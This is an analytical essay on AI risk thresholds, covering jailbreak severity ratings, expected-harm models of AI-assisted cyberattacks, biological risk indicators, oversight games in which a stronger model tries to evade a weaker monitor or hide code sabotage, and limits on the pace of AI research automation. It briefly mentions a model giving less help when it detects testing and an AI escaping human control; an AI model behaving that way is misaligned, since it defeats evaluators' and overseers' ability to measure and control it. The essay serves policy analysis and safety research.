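OpenAI's two thresholds fall on different levels of the table, and comparing them requires deciding how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At $13 million each, 50 deaths come to $650 million, reasonably close to California's $1 billion. But 2,000 deaths come to $26 billion, while OpenAI's financial threshold begins at $200 billion, so by this measure a purely financial disaster has to be nearly eight times as bad as a deadly one before OpenAI calls it severe.

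OpenAI may not have intended its two figures to be equivalent, but putting 50 deaths and $1 billion on the same level sets an exchange rate between them, even if no one states it.

Even an openly stated rate for converting deaths into money can give less weight to the deaths of poorer people. Economists derive such rates largely from what people will accept or pay for small changes in their own risk, and poorer people can afford to pay less. If a country valued a life at $1 million, a disaster that killed 50 people there would count as $50 million, or level 1. The same number of deaths in the United States would reach level 2. An international scale shouldn't rank the same number of deaths differently according to the victims' income, which is a strong reason to count deaths and money separately.

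Counting deaths and property damage separately can miss a disaster that combines them. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would stay below both of California's thresholds, although at $13 million per death the total harm would be nearly $1.5 billion. This flaw is serious in a law with a single cut-off but small on a scale with tenfold steps. With two kinds of harm, the total is at most twice the larger one, and doubling a harm moves it less than a third of the way to the next level. The editors of a common scale could therefore rate each kind of harm separately and use the higher rating, without converting every event into dollars.

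### The November 2026 proposal for federal levels

An unsigned American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. NIST would write them with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for implementing them.

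The proposal argues persuasively for setting levels first. Without them, regulators have no basis for requirements, courts struggle to decide who is liable, and the independent examiners the proposal would place inside AI companies have nothing to enforce.

The paper doesn't say how many levels there should be or what would separate them. It cites the Department of Energy's nuclear categories and the CDC's biosafety levels as models, but the nuclear categories grade the danger in a building before safeguards, while biosafety levels are sets of safeguards. An AI scheme could combine them by grading a model's abilities without safeguards and then attaching a set of precautions to each grade. If the agencies instead graded models with their safeguards in place, a very dangerous model with good filters could receive a low level, which would be wrong as soon as someone removed the filters or stole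 the model's weights.

Real incidents would help test the lower levels, but no AI incident has yet been severe enough to test the upper ones. The agencies would need to test those against hypothetical scenarios and disasters from other fields.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took three years to settle its safety goals, but AI models change so fast that a scale that took as long to write might arrive too late to be useful. Six months seems long enough to produce a rough first version based on expert judgement, but not to derive levels from measured risk.

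### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which grades ways of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much they would help someone carry out cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The article compares the framework to CVSS.

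Assessors score each of four components from 0 to 3. The first two measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely attackers are to find and use it.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
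| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating, so an easy, well-known jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability can't get a high rating.

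Anthropic had published a similar draft in July, with levels from 0 to 4. It also adds up scores for four components, but treats the total as a minimum that assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak had exposed one exceptionally dangerous software flaw. This protects against a formula that underestimates severity, although it leaves the final level partly to judgement.

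Adding such scores is not straightforward because they rank jailbreaks without measuring the size of the differences between them. A jailbreak that scores 2 for ease of discovery is easier to find than one that scores 1, but not necessarily twice as easy.

Adding up points can still work if every point, on every component, multiplies the danger by the same amount. For example, if each point makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous, two extra points make it nine times as dangerous. Anthropic seems to intend something like this, since it says each of its levels should be several times more serious than the last.

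But two jailbreaks with the same total score may not be equally dangerous. Suppose each point for capability gain makes an attack ten times as harmful, while each point for ease of discovery only doubles the number of attackers. A jailbreak that scores 3 for gain and 1 for discovery would then be five times as dangerous as one that scores 2 for each, if their other scores match. The Forum could reduce such errors by stating roughly how much each point multiplies the harm or the number of attackers, and checking this against actual attacks. Until then, the ratings are better for deciding which jailbreak to fix first than for setting a numerical limit on risk.

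### A baseline that moves

Both drafts measure a jailbreak against the tools that attackers already have, so its rating can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still the maximum of 10, because it doesn't depend on what other tools can do.

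A moving baseline makes sense for the engineers who repair safeguards, because they have limited time and fixing a jailbreak does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that a score of zero means ordinary security procedures should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

The same baseline would be misleading in a scale for the danger of models. Suppose that in 2026 attackers can break into 10% of hospital networks with freely available tools and 40% with a jailbroken model. By 2028 they can break into 60% with free tools and 65% with a newer jailbroken model. The gain from the jailbroken model has fallen from 30 percentage points to 5, so the newer model would probably get a lower rating, although attackers can use it to break into far more hospitals.

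When severity is measured against current tools, one company's careless release lowers the graded severity of every other company's jailbreaks, which is the "boiling frog" problem again. A common standard should therefore grade models against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2026, and use the moving baseline of current tools only to decide which weaknesses to repair first. In the hospital example, a developer would have to report that the model's success rate was 55 points above the 2026 baseline as well as 5 points above current tools.

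## Can a target be calculated from expected harm?

The severity levels in the last section rank how bad an event would be, but a target for a model also has to reflect how often such events would happen. Expected harm combines the two:

Expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × average harm per success

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into the networks of small clinics. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success costs the clinic $100,000, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A developer then releases a model that helps with such break-ins. Attempts rise to 15,000 a year and the success rate doubles to 2%, so the expected harm rises to $30 million a year, of which the model added $20 million.

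The extra attempts alone would have added $5 million, and the higher success rate alone $10 million. Together they add more than $15 million, because the extra attempts also succeed more often. A developer can learn something about the success rate from a hacking test, but little about how many more people will try.

The added harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* represents this with an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's servers. If serving only vetted customers cuts the factor to 0.05, the added harm in the example falls from $20 million to $1 million. The factor can exceed 1 for a model with published weights, because attackers can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

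The 5% is a share of harm, not of customers. A developer that turned away 95% of applicants might still admit half of the criminals who applied, and the exposure factor would then be closer to 50%.

With these figures, a regulator can turn a limit on harm into a requirement for safeguards. If the model may add at most $2 million in harm a year, the developer has to reduce exposure to 10%. But every figure here is invented, and real ones are hard to find.

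### Six steps from a test score to expected harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) proposes a six-step method for quantifying AI risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies that method to cyberattacks. SaferAI, the non-profit that scored developers' frameworks, led both projects.

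Analysts start by choosing scenarios. Typical lists of attackers, targets and methods combine into 560 scenarios, so the cyber team kept nine that were realistic, common in the historical record and likely to change with AI. The nine range from amateurs who send phishing emails to a state agency that steals secrets.

In the second step, the analysts split each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They then divide the chance of success into stages. An attacker who must pass three stages, with a 50% chance at each, succeeds 12.5% of the time. If one stage has two independent ways through, each with a 50% chance, the attacker passes that stage 75% of the time and the overall chance of success rises to about 19%.

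Next, the analysts estimate the baseline, which is the harm that would occur if AI gave attackers no useful help. They use police data, security companies' reports and past cases, most of them from before criminals widely used AI. An outside expert reviews the figures. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert.

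The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, the test scores that stand in for parts of the risk. A suitable test must be unsaturated, meaning the best models still score well below the maximum. It must also be accepted by other researchers as a good measure and contain tasks that resemble what attackers do. The cyber team considered 24 tests and used two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and in BountyBench, a model must find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws. Neither measures how well a model deceives people, so the estimates for phishing are based on tests of other skills.

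No data link scores on these tests to the number of successful attacks, so in the fifth step experts estimate the relationship. The researchers ask each expert to imagine a model that can solve a certain task and nothing harder, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to it would be to get through a given stage of an attack. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those values. They then discuss one another's reasons and estimate again in private.

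Estimating expected harm takes a lot of work. The cyber team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which meant 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

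Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. It randomly picks a value for each quantity from the range one expert considers plausible, calculates the total harm, and repeats this many times using different experts' ranges. The result is a range of possible totals and how likely each one is.

A simplified version of the clinic example shows why the range is useful. Suppose the number of attempts with AI is equally likely to be 5,000 or 25,000, and the success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The averages are still 15,000 and 2%, but the four equally likely combinations give harms of $5 million, $15 million, $25 million and $75 million. The average harm is $30 million, as before. A regulator with a limit of $50 million might approve the model based on that average alone, despite a one in four chance that the harm would be $75 million.

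The simulation also has to include which estimates depend on which others, and Murray and colleagues record this in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends using these networks to set thresholds. Jackson and colleagues list scenario-based estimates and Bayesian networks as the two main approaches so far.

### What the cyber study found

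In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single quantity explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

The estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a powerful state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers more than help them. But part of the decrease came from their often giving narrower uncertainty ranges than the baseline, which had allowed for some very large losses that raised the average.

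The researchers could compare human and simulated experts only on ransomware attacks against small companies. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities compounds these differences, so three estimates that are each 70% lower give a product that is 97% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

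The humans also made mistakes. One apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, which implies that a model that can solve the hardest task is no more useful to criminals than one that can solve only the easiest. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and recommend using them mainly to see where risk is growing and which defences deserve priority.

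The tests also became outdated quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench's tasks when the researchers ran their simulations. By the following July, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the best score was about 93%, too high for the test to distinguish between new models. The researchers had prepared for this by also estimating the harm from a model that solves every task in both tests, and those estimates were considerably higher. But nobody can use the same tests to estimate how much more harm a still better model would cause.

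Murray and colleagues would derive a target from such estimates by first working out each scenario's share of the total risk. If ransomware attacks on small companies made up a tenth of all cyber harm, and the limit on added harm were $1 billion a year, their share of the limit would be $100 million a year. The developer would then calculate how well its safeguards must work to stay within that share, and measure whether they work that well. The first step is the weak point, because nobody knows the shares well.

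### A cyber estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a worldwide total instead of a panel of experts. Its baseline is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence as well as losses. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure best read as a minimum.

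The researchers divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each if anyone could use it. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each. They assume AI would add 16 million attempts, of which 12% would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume AI would add 5,000 attempts, of which 60% would succeed and cost $4 million each, adding $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate that AI would add $67.9 billion a year.

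This total includes only the new attempts, but existing criminals could use the model too. If they all did, and the paper's success rates for the six more common kinds of attack applied to every attempt, the total would be about $164 billion.

The table shows how the result changes with the type of release and the size of the baseline.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year, $500 billion baseline | Added harm for baselines from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
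|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

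The researchers compare these totals with $1 billion, the figure in California's SB 53. To reduce $67.9 billion to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. That percentage would be 7.4% with the lowest baseline and 0.7% with the highest.

As the paper acknowledges, California's $1 billion threshold applies to damage from a single incident, whereas $67.9 billion is the total damage from a year of attacks. The added phishing consists of 1.92 million successful attacks at $10,000 each, so a model could exceed the paper's limit many times over without causing a single catastrophe as California defines it. A regulator that wanted to limit yearly harm would have to choose a yearly figure.

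### Which numbers are guesses

Only the $500 billion baseline and the 60% success rate have a direct source outside the paper. The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the other main inputs themselves. These are how the baseline divides among the ten kinds of attack, how many attempts AI adds, most of the success rates, and every exposure factor.

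The result for vetted customers is therefore fragile. It depends on guesses, including one that vetting and monitoring cut the harm from the least skilled attackers to 0.1% of its level under public access. If overall exposure were a little over three times the researchers' estimate, the $0.32 billion would rise above $1 billion. The 1.5% figure is a useful audit target, but no one has shown that a real vetting scheme achieves it.

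The researchers are confident in one conclusion, that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion a year in expected harm. Even the lowest baseline gives $13.6 billion. If defenders cancelled out all the added phishing, fraud and other common attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

The conclusion is less secure when several assumptions change at once. A simulated network is not a real company, and multiplying the paper's success rates for each stage gives 8.4% for attacks on large companies instead of 60%. The researchers leave this sevenfold gap as an open question. With the 8.4% figure and the common attacks cancelled out, the added harm is about $2.8 billion. With the lowest baseline as well, it is slightly more than $500 million, which is below the line. The conclusion is probably right, because all three assumptions would have to be wrong in the same direction to overturn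 it.

The $1 billion line also doesn't separate dangerous models from earlier ones. If a model never completed the simulated attack and the other guesses stayed the same, the paper's method would still put the added harm at $49.9 billion, so by this standard ordinary public access to earlier models was already unacceptable.

### The proposed cyber floor

The threshold that the paper proposes does not depend on these calculations. It is a minimum standard that any developer may exceed. A developer would have to add safeguards to any model that completes all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network within 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The developer would fix the number of attempts and the software around the model in advance. A later section covers the statistics.

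The researchers chose this point because no model had reached it before 2026.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

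GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the same number of steps on average, but Mythos Preview finished all of them three times as often. The full-completion rate is therefore a better guide than average steps to whether a model can carry out a whole attack. A trigger set at any rate above zero is also easier to defend than one set at, say, 5%, because nobody has to explain why it isn't 4% or 6%.

The fixed token budget prevents a developer from passing the test by giving the model too few tokens. When testers increased the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and showed no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes with 100 million tokens might finish with a billion, which a wealthy attacker could afford.

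Both of the April 2026 models would have triggered this floor. Outsiders would then have had the same reason to expect precautions from both companies, though the floor would not have banned either release.

Like any capability threshold, the floor is only a proxy for harm. It may already be out of date, because Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, would presumably cross it too, and it would then no longer separate the leading models. The paper suggests higher levels, one for models that find unknown flaws unaided and one for models that break into well-defended networks unaided. It proposes a test for the first but no numerical limit for either.

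### Why the method gives no biological floor

The same paper tries to derive a limit for biological weapons and concludes that nobody can set one yet. The formula still applies, with casualties in place of dollars, but nobody has observed any of its three quantities. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero. The chance that a modern attempt would succeed from start to finish is unknown, and the number of casualties it would cause is hypothetical.

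If one expert puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of a hundred. Fifty years without one would not show who was right, because both experts would expect that. Cyber experts, by contrast, can check their estimates against thousands of recorded attacks.

Developers also lack a suitable indicator. It would have to be unsaturated, be validated across companies, and cover the whole path from an idea to actual harm, and no existing test meets all three requirements.

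| Indicator | Unsaturated | Validated across companies | Covers the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | No | Partly | No |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Not a test with a maximum score | No | Nearly |
| Cyber range, for comparison | Yes, in April 2026 | Partly | Yes |

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge, the best models scored about 52% and human experts about 22%, but knowledge is only part of what causing harm requires. If planners already succeed at the first stage of a project 90% of the time, perfect advice on that stage can raise their overall chance of success by no more than a ninth. Perfect advice on a stage that succeeds only 1% of the time could raise it as much as a hundredfold, so a useful indicator has to cover the hardest stages.

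Anthropic's trials come closer, because they measure how much better people do with a model's help. Participants did 1.82 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as well with Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Assessors then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A model might also give less help if it detects that it is being tested. Other companies can't repeat the trials, because Anthropic has not standardised them.

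An earlier trial by RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans made with the AI of the time and those made with the internet alone. The trial graded whole plans, so it can't show which stage a better model might make easier.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the floor it would set if the evidence existed. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor would apply if the improvement exceeded a preset multiple, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results and most of the improvement came from the hardest stages. A group of organisations led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit, is working on methods to obtain these estimates.

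These stages are currently an obstacle because they require practical work as well as knowledge. The paper warns against relying on them for long, since laboratory automation and specialised biological software may make the practical work easier. The lack of a biological floor is therefore a gap in measurement and not evidence that the risk is small.

### Objections to numerical estimates

One objection is that such figures look far more precise than they are. The $67.9 billion is given to three significant figures, although its baseline could be five times too high. The paper also leaves out the Monte Carlo step and reports single values, so readers can't see how the uncertainties in its guesses combine.

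Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, for example over the 16 million extra phishing attempts. Numerical predictions can also be tested. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage by ten and the yearly statistics barely change, the model needs revising, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage fits almost any outcome. This is a good argument for publishing estimates, but a weaker one for enforcing them. Rounded ranges would give readers a more accurate idea of how much the researchers know.

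The calculation is also difficult because attackers adapt. Criminals drop methods that stop paying, and more of them try a method when it becomes more likely to succeed. In the earlier example with four combinations, attempts and success rates varied independently. If they instead rise and fall together, only the $5 million and $75 million cases remain, and the average rises from $30 million to $40 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out this link. An AI agent that works unsupervised could invalidate the calculation, because the number of attacks might then depend on the available computing power rather than the number of criminals.

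The researchers' answer is to update the estimates regularly and replace outdated scenarios. That works for gradual changes, such as ransomware gangs dropping encryption and only threatening to publish files. It helps less with a new kind of attack, which has no baseline to update.

Both cyber estimates also leave out the benefits to defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion if better defences prevented half of the added harm from common attacks, and to $30.7 billion if they prevented three quarters. The paper acknowledges that its figure is an upper bound because of this omission, and that assuming no benefit to defenders is least plausible for common attacks such as phishing,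 which make up most of the total.

The omission matters more for decisions about access. A developer that cuts its exposure factor to 5% by locking out 95% of attackers may lock out most defenders as well. The present formula counts only the attacks that restricted access prevented, while a calculation of net harm would also credit Anthropic for any flaws that Project Glasswing members fixed with Mythos Preview.

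Rare, extreme losses are the hardest problem for a method that relies on averages. Suppose a type of attack causes $10 million of damage in 999 years out of 1,000 and $100 billion in the remaining year. The average is about $110 million a year, eleven times the damage in a typical year, and nearly all of it comes from an event that has probably never been recorded. Experts who estimate the average from experience will miss that event. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates such risks and want analysts to model them separately.

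The two most damaging kinds of attack in the $67.9 billion estimate, disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise of systems on a national scale, account for $30 billion of the baseline. The researchers assume that AI helps very little with either, so the two add only about $10 million to the total. If a model doubled the success rate of existing attacks of these kinds, it would add $30 billion. These attacks are also the most likely to exceed California's threshold in a single incident.

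A limit on average harm can therefore miss the events that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. For example, a regulator could require that a model have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a single incident costing more than $1 billion. Such a limit would match the wording of California's law much better than a yearly total does, but someone would still have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

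## Can limits be set on the level or pace of AI capability?

Analysts can estimate the harm from phishing by counting attempts, successes and losses, but this method doesn't work for a developer losing control of a model. Loss of control has never happened on a catastrophic scale, there are no criminals whose attempts could be counted, and the damage could range from a broken server to human extinction. The method suits automated AI research even less, because its main effect is to amplify other hazards.

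For automated research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore proposes limiting how fast AI models improve, rather than limiting expected harm. OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable models become. A developer can check either limit by testing its models, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But neither limit specifies an allowed level of risk.

### Calculating the probability of losing control

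*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a vastly more capable AI escapes human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Compton later said he would have stopped the project if the calculated odds had been above about 3 in 1 million, and that they came out slightly lower.

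Tegmark and his colleagues treat oversight as a contest between a weaker model that guards and a stronger one that tries to get past it. They had language models play four such games, including a debate and a search for sabotage hidden in computer code, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which people check a slightly stronger model, which checks a stronger one, and so on. If the final model was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in the debate game and 9% to 14% of the time in the others. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to take about 91% of the points.

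The estimated chance of failure therefore ranges from 48% to 91% depending on the game, and nobody knows which game most resembles oversight of a real system. The estimate also depends on the assumed gap in ability, and it assumes that the stronger model tries to escape and that trends among today's models will continue in future ones. Compton's colleagues, by contrast, could use measured properties of atomic nuclei.

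Such a probability would mostly reflect the developer's assumptions, so publishing the measurements behind it would be more useful. For example, a developer could report how often a weaker monitor catches a stronger model's sabotage, and how that rate changes as the capability gap between them grows.

### Five times the trend for three months

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets a pace limit that applies when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The researchers wanted a condition that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted in their own frameworks. OpenAI's Critical level refers to a fivefold speed-up over "several months", Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of the pace, and Google DeepMind's refers to a substantial acceleration that it does not quantify.

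Setting a limit on capability first requires a way to measure it. The researchers use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many benchmarks. Epoch can keep adding harder tests, so the index need not become saturated as a single benchmark can.

The second step is to find the normal rate of progress by fitting a trend line to scores from either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. This period has to stay fixed because, if each year were compared with the year before, a company that doubled its pace every year would always appear to be going only twice as fast as normal, even after five years, when its pace would be 32 times the original.

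In the third step, the assessor takes a company's newest frontier model and one released at least three months earlier. The assessor divides the difference in their scores by the time between their releases to get the current rate of progress, then compares that rate with the trend.

The researchers tried this on Claude Mythos Preview. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, which is a gain of about 43.6 points a year. They based the trend on the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when Anthropic gained 16 points, or about 16.4 a year. Progress to Mythos Preview was therefore 2.66 times as fast as the trend. To reach the fivefold limit in exactly three months, Anthropic would have had to gain about 20 points.

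Short gaps between models make the result unreliable. A two-point error in one score changes the ratio by about 0.3 over 134 days, but by 0.7 over the 61 days between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The three-month minimum reduces this problem. Scores also depend on how much computing power a model is allowed to use during a test and on the software around it.

A company could also lower its measured rate of progress by delaying publication. If it gained 21 points in three months and then withheld the model for three more, its measured rate would halve. The researchers would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know it.

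The test can't show why progress sped up, so a company that suddenly bought far more computing power might cross the limit without automating any research. The researchers suggest checking whether computing power jumped at the same time. They also argue that rapid progress deserves precautions whatever its cause, because it leaves defenders less time to adapt. That is a good reason to use the limit as a general alarm, but crossing it still wouldn't be a reliable sign that AI is improving itself.

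The warning also comes late, because a model's score reflects the help its developers got from earlier models. By the time the score shows a fivefold pace, the new model is already available to help build the next one.

### Why five times for three months resembles twice for a year

OpenAI's and Anthropic's numbers look very different but can add the same amount of progress. At five times the normal speed, three months bring fifteen months' worth of progress, which is twelve months more than usual. At twice the normal speed, a year brings twenty-four months' worth, again twelve more than usual. In general:

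Extra progress = (speed relative to trend − 1) × duration

An appendix to the paper derives the same result whether capability rises by a steady number of points or grows exponentially. The derivation assumes that "several months" means three, and that AI progressed as fast in 2024 as it did on average from 2018 to 2024. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as that average, OpenAI's threshold would add 19.5 months of average progress instead of 12.

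Even with equal baselines, a company can cross one threshold without crossing the other. A company that progressed at four times the trend would gain 36 extra months each year, three times what either threshold adds, without ever reaching the fivefold limit. The researchers chose the fivefold version because it is harder to trigger, so all three companies should be able to accept it as a minimum. But a limit on the extra progress itself, such as twelve months' worth within any one year, would cover both short bursts and steady acceleration.

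### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's threshold, as worded in April 2026, is met when the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

Anthropic's estimates approached this threshold over the year. In August, the company said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version stated this with less certainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, Anthropic put the figure at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

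METR's staff worked inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

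The estimate may be too high or too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But if AI takes over more research tasks, progress could accelerate beyond what past scores suggest. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

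The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two, so whether Anthropic has to act depends on the standard of proof. It would not yet have to act if the rule required 95% confidence that a doubling had occurred, but it would if the rule required action unless a doubling could be ruled out with the same confidence. The April wording specifies no confidence level. The fivefold limit would clearly not have been reached, because the whole interval lies far below five, even though a speed-up of 1.9 sustained for a year adds nearly eleven months of extra progress.

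On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers both expected and observed progress. Given the filing, the part of Anthropic's policy that the Financial Times reported as activated was probably the part on automated research.

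METR had disputed Anthropic's earlier judgements. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because it relied on a survey of too few model users. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

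Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is somewhat persuasive for research methods but weaker for a limit on pace that relies on scores, because a rival learns little about how to improve a model from its scores alone.

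### Measuring the level of capability with perplexity

A limit on pace can let a company reach any level of capability, as long as it gets there slowly. OpenAI's proposal concerns the level itself and uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Given the words "The ambulance took her to the", a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gives "hospital" 80% and "clinic" 5%. Its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If that token is "hospital", the score is 0.22, and if it is "clinic", the score is 3.0. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave the correct token 100% would score 0.

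The average of these scores over a long text is the model's cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of that average. It is, in effect, the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. A model that guessed blindly among four tokens every time would have a perplexity of 4 and a log-perplexity of about 1.39.

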